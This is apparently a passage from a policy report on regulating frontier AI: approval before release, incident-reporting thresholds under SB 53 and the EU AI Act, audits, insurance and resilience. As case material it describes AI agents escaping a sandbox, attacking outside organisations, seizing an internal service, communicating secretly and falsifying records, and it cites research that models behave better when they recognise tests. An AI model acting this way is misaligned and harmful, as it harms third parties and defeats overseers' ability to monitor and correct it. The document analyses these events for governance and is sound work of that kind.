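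The company first tests the service itself or hires a testing firm. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and information about its training data. Provincial officials run their own tests before national officials make the decision.

A technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as content that undermines state power or national unity, and nine concern discrimination. The rest mostly cover unfair business practices and violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions and has to meet these targets:

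| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| General questions about the listed risks | At least 90 percent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the service should answer | No more than 5 percent refused |

The last target stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. But these targets apply to content, where unacceptable answers to one question in ten may embarrass the chatbot's maker. A model that gives one in ten would-be attackers a working recipe for a pathogen could cause a catastrophe, yet the 2024 standard mentions dangers such as self-replication and help with weapons only as longer-term concerns.

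The whole process often takes several months. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie to invited users in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until 31 August, after the new rules had taken effect. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. An app that uses an accepted model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

These numbers show that a government can vet hundreds of AI services before release, but not how accurately it does so, because the regulator does not publish refusals. Chinese companies have produced many of the best open-weight models despite this process, so it has not crippled the industry, although it may have delayed or prevented useful services.

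After launch, companies must give users a way to report problems and must report "illegal content" to the government (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The regulator can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

### The Hugging Face attack under each law

A Cal OES official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident:

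| Category in SB 53 | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Control lost, but nobody hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

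The fourth category excludes evaluations designed to provoke deception of this kind. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law therefore excluded OpenAI's test. That is doubtful, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability. The outside researchers later found that agents had communicated secretly and falsified parts of their records, but did not publish this until 16 days after the hearing. It is harder to determine whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the research institute LawAI argues that a developer cannot judge this with confidence.

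Legislators had helped create the gap through late amendments that, according to the Assembly analysis, limited some categories to cases of actual harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has since adopted California's definition, so its law probably has the same gap.

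OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, but it is not clear that the law required this. The Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

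Legislators did not adapt this definition when they added the rules on models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that only harm to property could plausibly cover the attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition leaves out most cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. The European Commission (2025) has also drafted separate guidance on serious incidents for high-risk systems, but the duties for those systems are now postponed, and the guidance does not cover the duty on models.

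It is also unclear which models the Act covers. It clearly applies to models on the EU market, but most of the agents ran on OpenAI's internal research model. The others ran on GPT-5.6, which had been on the market for only two days when the break-in began. If the launch had been a week later, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it owed the EU no report. The opposing argument is that a developer's duties begin while it is still building a model for the EU market. This argument has some support in the Act's preamble, which refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* shows.

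OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly in other cases. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online store of free software components. Independent researchers revealed this in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm that. The Commission confirmed the company had filed no incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also had not reported that its agents used a German website as a message board.

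China's interim measures would not have covered a similar attack by a Chinese developer's agents, because they exempt research and internal use and require reports only about content. Cybersecurity rules might still have required the victim to report a serious breach.

Reporting an incident to the AI Office does not guarantee an investigation. The office can appoint experts to evaluate a model, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU law does not require an outside inquiry into an incident or require developers to share the lessons with one another.

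### Thresholds and near misses in other industries

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Mandatory reports usually cover serious harm, but most safety incidents are near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. If a law required reports only after deaths or injuries, regulators would miss most of the evidence that could help prevent them.

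Companies also take advantage of vague or narrow thresholds. When American rules were unclear about which safety-defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problem. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

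Defining a reportable incident can take years. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Voluntary reporting could bring in more reports of near misses, but it depends on trust. NASA's confidential system for aviation has received more than two million reports. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined a similar system for railways, which NASA also ran. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

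A duty to report every near miss could produce too many reports. Developers and researchers were already examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September. If a regulator received 20,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each, it would need about a dozen full-time staff. That is affordable, but an hour is only enough to decide whether a report deserves a proper investigation.

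### Proposed repairs

GovAI, a research centre, recommends seven changes to American state laws and EU rules. Most address a weakness that the Hugging Face case exposed:

| GovAI's proposal | Related problem in the OpenAI cases |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Agents took over an internal OpenAI service before the attack |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Most of the agents ran on an internal model |
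| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI chose the investigators and set their limits |
| Make agents easier to trace to their developer | Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it |
| Specify which records developers must keep | Investigators depended on records that OpenAI selected |
| Try legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI filed no EU report on RubyGems |
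| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI's repair failed within days |

The independent investigations would fill the largest gap, since officials learn from a report only what the company already believes. Legal protection is harder to get right. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely work both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. But broad protection could let a company excuse reckless tests by reporting the results. Rules modelled on aviation could protect prompt reports of unintentional near misses but exclude incidents that harm outsiders.

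LawAI proposes that California base most reporting requirements on events a developer can observe instead of judgements about risk. A company would have to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, or any time a model got around its controls, whether or not it caused harm. This should work better than asking a company to decide whether its own model has become materially more dangerous. LawAI would also let Cal OES demand records and testimony, and would extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models, including those below the 10²⁶ threshold. More efficient training lets developers build very capable models with less computing power, so the current threshold could exclude some of the models that matter most.

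California may go further. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The recommendations, which are not yet law, would also give the state the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August it called for California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

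Any new reporting duty will also need shorter deadlines. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services. If SB 53 had covered that discovery, its 15-day limit would have made the report due by 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke in. A 24-hour limit would have required a report by 6 July, the day before OpenAI restarted the tests.

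## Speed and irreversible harm at the AI frontier

The main argument for making developers wait for approval is that some AI harms may be permanent. Faster incident reports help only if somebody can still contain the harm when the report arrives. The main objection is speed, because a developer may replace a model within weeks of an official's decision on it.

### Can officials approve a frontier model?

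Drug approval works under conditions that other industries may lack. According to Carpenter and Ezell, a regulator must be able to identify the product and the company, measure the product's risks with tests, see what the company is developing and testing, and stop unapproved activity. In 2024 they suggested that frontier AI did not yet meet these conditions, though it might later. Since then, it has become easier to identify companies and stop unapproved activity, but tests have improved much less.

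A drug molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so results from thousands of patients all apply to the same product. A developer or customer can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, and any of these can change the risk. Approval of the launch version is therefore weak evidence about the same model in another setting. Officials could easily identify the models they held back in 2026, because companies launch flagship models under a name and on a date. But the GPT-5.6 they reviewed had safeguards that OpenAI switched off for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

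The companies are easier to identify. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and the largest now employ people to write safety frameworks and answer officials' questions. That number may grow. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that training a capability that requires huge computing power today will require much less within six to 18 months.

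Officials still see little of what these companies do. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Ball writes that CAISI, the federal testing centre, reportedly spent much of the period after the Mythos announcement under a stop-work order. Large training runs need large data centres, so the firms that supply computing power could reveal that a run is under way, but not what the developer's tests found. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. That would be a large improvement, but either company could withdraw the promise.

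The Fable order showed that American officials can stop an American developer within hours, but they cannot stop a company in China from training a model. Carpenter and Ezell warn that strict rules may also drive laboratories to countries with looser ones. The opposite happened with medicines. Europe long had weaker drug approval than the United States but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider European rules stricter. That change took decades, however. A badly tested pill also mostly harms the people who take it, whereas an attacker can use a model from one country against computers in another.

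### What tests can show

Drug reviewers can estimate the odds of familiar side effects such as liver damage. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such risks from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot estimate their odds. With AI, people may not even be able to list all the possible events. Testers can measure how well a model exploits software flaws, but they have no established way to estimate the chance that it will help start a pandemic or resist a shutdown.

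The 2026 tests detected some dangerous abilities but did not predict everything that followed. Fable 5's testers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, but Amazon's researchers bypassed some of its safeguards within three days of its launch. Officials spent weeks testing GPT-5.6, but nothing they have published suggests they expected agents running on it to join hundreds of other agents in attacking a company.

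Reviewers are especially likely to miss rare behaviour. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. That is about one in 35,000, so if every run carried the same risk, a review of 1,000 runs would have had about a 3 percent chance of including at least one case. In practice the risk varied, because the models could break in only from a test environment with a route to the internet. But a model with millions of users will be used in many situations that no reviewer has tried.

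A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of test interactions from records of ordinary use. The best models did so far better than chance, though not as well as people. Work that year by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggested that models misbehave less when they think someone is testing them. Test results may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in use.

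For these reasons, tests are better at proving danger than safety. If a model writes a working exploit in a test, the testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have held back. A regulator could use today's methods to refuse to approve a model after finding a specific danger. But if it required proof of safety, it would have to block nearly everything or accept weak proof.

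Ball thinks developers can learn what good safeguards look like only from large-scale use, and that Anthropic would have quickly improved Fable's safeguards if it had stayed on the market. This is convincing for common problems that users will report within days, such as a safeguard that blocks harmless coding requests. But large-scale use is a poor way to learn whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

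### Thirty days of review and eight weeks between models

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days later. The federal review could last up to 30 days, more than half of that interval. A review that took ten months, the FDA's target, would have lasted more than five times as long as the interval.

Ball adds that a developer recoups much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up and prices fall, so each week of delay is expensive. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this in June 2026, but the argument is plausible. How much a delay costs a company depends on whether its rivals have to wait too.

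Suppose two developers overtake each other every 56 days. If both face a 30-day review, the main effect is that users get each model a month later, since each model still leads for 56 days. If only one developer faces review, its lead shrinks to 26 days, and it loses more than half of the period when its model earns the most. American developers would fall between these two cases, because their American rivals would also wait but their Chinese rivals would not. Officials can shorten the delay by starting the review before the model is finished, as they did with GPT-5.6.

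Investigation also has trouble keeping up. At OpenAI, almost two months passed between the first warning and the discovery of the attack, and the outside researchers published their findings only days before the next model came out. At that summer's pace, an inquiry lasting 12 to 24 months, as the NTSB's often do, would end after six to 13 more releases. Its findings might still be useful if the later models had the same weaknesses or the same people managed their development.

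Not every update needs a fresh review, either. The FDA already approves some changes to medical software in advance. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress, would require a new report only for a new model or a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature or releasing the weights in a way that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Officials would have 180 days to write detailed criteria. This approach should work while developers release models in distinct versions. Ball expects that models may eventually keep learning in use, with weights that change hourly and differ for every user, and then there would be no fixed version to approve.

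Developers also have some choice over their pace. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI promised that month to slow down, and that OpenAI suspended training of its most advanced models. If developers think they are moving too fast, the short interval between models is a weak reason to give up on review.

### When withdrawal comes too late

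When the FDA withdraws a drug, pharmacies can stop selling it, but no one can recall an AI model once its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, have been published, because anyone may have copied them. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, and theft can happen before release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company had yet reached the third of the research institute RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs.

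Most published models do far more good than harm, and a dangerous ability that one developer withholds will often appear elsewhere. Refusing a release may therefore only delay the danger. The delay is still worthwhile if defenders use it to repair the systems attackers would target.

Catastrophic misuse can be irreversible even if the developer keeps the model's weights private. If someone used a model to help start a pandemic, switching the model off would not stop the pandemic. The damage could run to trillions of dollars, more than any developer could pay, and victims might never learn which model the attacker had used. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) points out that courts struggle with much simpler cases. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives harmful advice, a patient may have a claim against the local company,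 but the American developer's liability is unsettled. Tran looks to nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries for alternatives, such as shared compensation funds, which could pay victims faster but could not reverse a pandemic.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably stop or correct a model, so an order to withdraw it may have no effect. OpenAI shut down its agents in July, but a scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned that stopping that incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable systems. The likelihood of such a disaster is disputed. Carpenter and Ezell caution that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and that regulators should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

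The case for requiring approval before release also depends on how good the tests are. In the earlier invented example, a good test justified a three-month delay if the irreversible loss exceeded about 32 months of the product's benefits. With a weaker test, the loss had to exceed 58 months of benefits.

### Small failures as warnings

Investigation can help prevent an irreversible disaster if smaller failures with the same causes come first. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had used an improvised message board and taken over an internal service. If a future disaster began with poorly monitored agents and managers in a hurry, similar warning signs would probably come first, and a regulator that studied them could act in time.

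Some disasters might give no warning. A terrorist needs to succeed only once and has good reason to keep any trial runs secret. A dangerous ability may also first appear in a more capable model, so earlier models would not have failed in the same way. And if a developer uses training to remove every kind of misbehaviour it detects in a model, the kinds that remain may be those the developer cannot detect.

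A long record without a catastrophe is limited evidence of safety. If investigators examine *n* independent episodes and find no catastrophe, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*. For 20,000 episodes, that is about one in 6,700. At that upper limit, a million similar episodes would produce about 150 catastrophes on average. The calculation assumes that future models will behave like past ones, although developers are trying to make them more capable.

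Carpenter and Ezell would generally have regulators start with lighter rules and learn from them, as the United States did with drugs between 1906 and 1938. They acknowledge that this approach has a serious weakness for catastrophic risks, because society may not recover from the first disaster well enough to apply what it learned.

### Where to put the gate

Belfield suggests introducing approval gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a structured argument that each run was acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for a power plant. Eventually they might need permission to train a model and again to release it. Governments could enforce this by denying advanced chips to companies that refused to comply.

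| Gate | Evidence available | Harm it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts of ability, security and test plans | Theft or escape of a model too dangerous to build | Nobody yet knows what the model can do |
| Before internal use | First tests under containment | Accidents inside the company and attacks by its agents | Officials need access to secret models |
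| Before release | Full tests, with and without safeguards | Misuse by customers and permanent release of weights | Misses everything that happens during development |

Belfield assumed that only a few companies would train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. At the pace of training in 2026, requiring permission for every run would be a much heavier burden. Officials would also have to judge a model's abilities before training, when even the developer cannot predict them. They could more usefully check the company's security and containment, which they can inspect before the model exists.

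Requiring approval before internal use would have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The developer could also agree in advance on events that would suspend its permission to use the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a set amount, so nobody has to decide in a panic. For an AI developer, the trigger might be an agent gaining administrator control of a company system, as happened at OpenAI before the attack.

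Reviewers who assess a model before release have the best evidence about how customers could misuse it. They should treat publishing the model's weights as a separate decision from allowing access through the developer's own servers, because the developer can end that access the same day.

### Audits and emergency powers

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below:

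| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly outside audit |
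| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

A developer could publish its report and release the model the same day, so none of this amounts to approval. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when the government restricted Fable 5. The emergency order would also become the only way federal officials could restrict a model on these grounds, making it harder to use export controls for the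 same purpose.

The verifiers are the part of the bill most likely to stop a dangerous model before release. They could see a company's unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it had checked proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy. This gives it a reason to report problems even though the developer pays it.

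But verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $200 billion and it could cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes, but at 3 percent the loss is $300 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one.

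The bill handles incidents better than California's law. It covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt, and would give developers 72 hours to report it. If the takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July counted as a loss of control, the company would have had to report it by 8 July, after the tests restarted but three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The computing threshold is less well designed, because officials could raise it but not lower it as training becomes more efficient.

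A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow or shut down their most advanced models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. An order to stop a model is useless if nobody can carry it out, so the technical requirement would strengthen the FRONTIER Act. But Congress would have to decide which department gives the orders.

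Neither bill had become law by early December. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still showed that bill in committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of that month, none of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Unpassed bills expire in January, when Democrats are due to take control of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the change in control could bring a federal standard.

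### An industry body, private auditors and insurers

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different design in July 2026, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the SEC supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States, which would give a body funded by its own members control over release.

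In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They propose that only neutral money fund the writing of safety standards, that industry pay for shared testing tools, and that independent institutions run the evaluations. Companies would have to commit both money and access, including to unreleased models, for several years. Because the science of testing is immature, they would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model version.

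A review also needs enough staff and the power to refuse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were short-staffed, developers could release their models without a completed test.

Ball would regulate the company instead of each model, as he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer makes many models, and some of its most important decisions concern how it uses them internally. Ball wants government-licensed private auditors to check those decisions, because private firms can pay more than a government agency and buy computing power faster. He concedes that the auditors would at first mainly check each company against its own safety framework,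 since nobody yet knows how to write a much better standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that an independent auditing market does not yet exist. It wants the government to do the checking first and keep the authority to act if private auditors later fail.

An audit of a company suits a fast-moving industry because it does not have to start again with every model. But an auditor might find that a company had followed its framework perfectly and was about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, and someone would still need the power to stop the release. Under Ball's plan, the main penalty is losing a certificate. The company might then lose customers and insurance, but the weights would remain public.

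Insurers could also act as private regulators. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an insurer that could face a large claim has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes, where developers may be overconfident or unable to pay. He would require the few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer they own jointly. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone.

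If AI developers needed insurance to operate, an insurer could stop a developer by refusing to insure it, much as a regulator could by refusing approval. But an insurer has a financial stake only in losses up to the policy's limit. A company with $20 billion in assets and $100 billion of insurance could pay for only 12 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Insurers have also underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged companies to meet formal requirements instead of improving safety. Compulsory insurance would probably improve precautions against large accidents that an insurer can survive, but not against disasters that would bankrupt both the insurer and the developer.

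### Preparing for what gets through

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience measures include patching software quickly, screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for unusual outbreaks of disease. A patched hospital network is safer whether an attacker uses an approved model, a stolen one or an open model from abroad, and no American approval requirement offers such broad protection.

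Resilience also reduces the damage from a model that is wrongly approved. Requiring approval before release, in turn, gives defenders time to prepare. The time they need depends on the threat. Software companies can often issue a patch within days, but even a fast vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Delaying release is therefore likely to be more useful for a model that could help design a pathogen than for one that finds software flaws.
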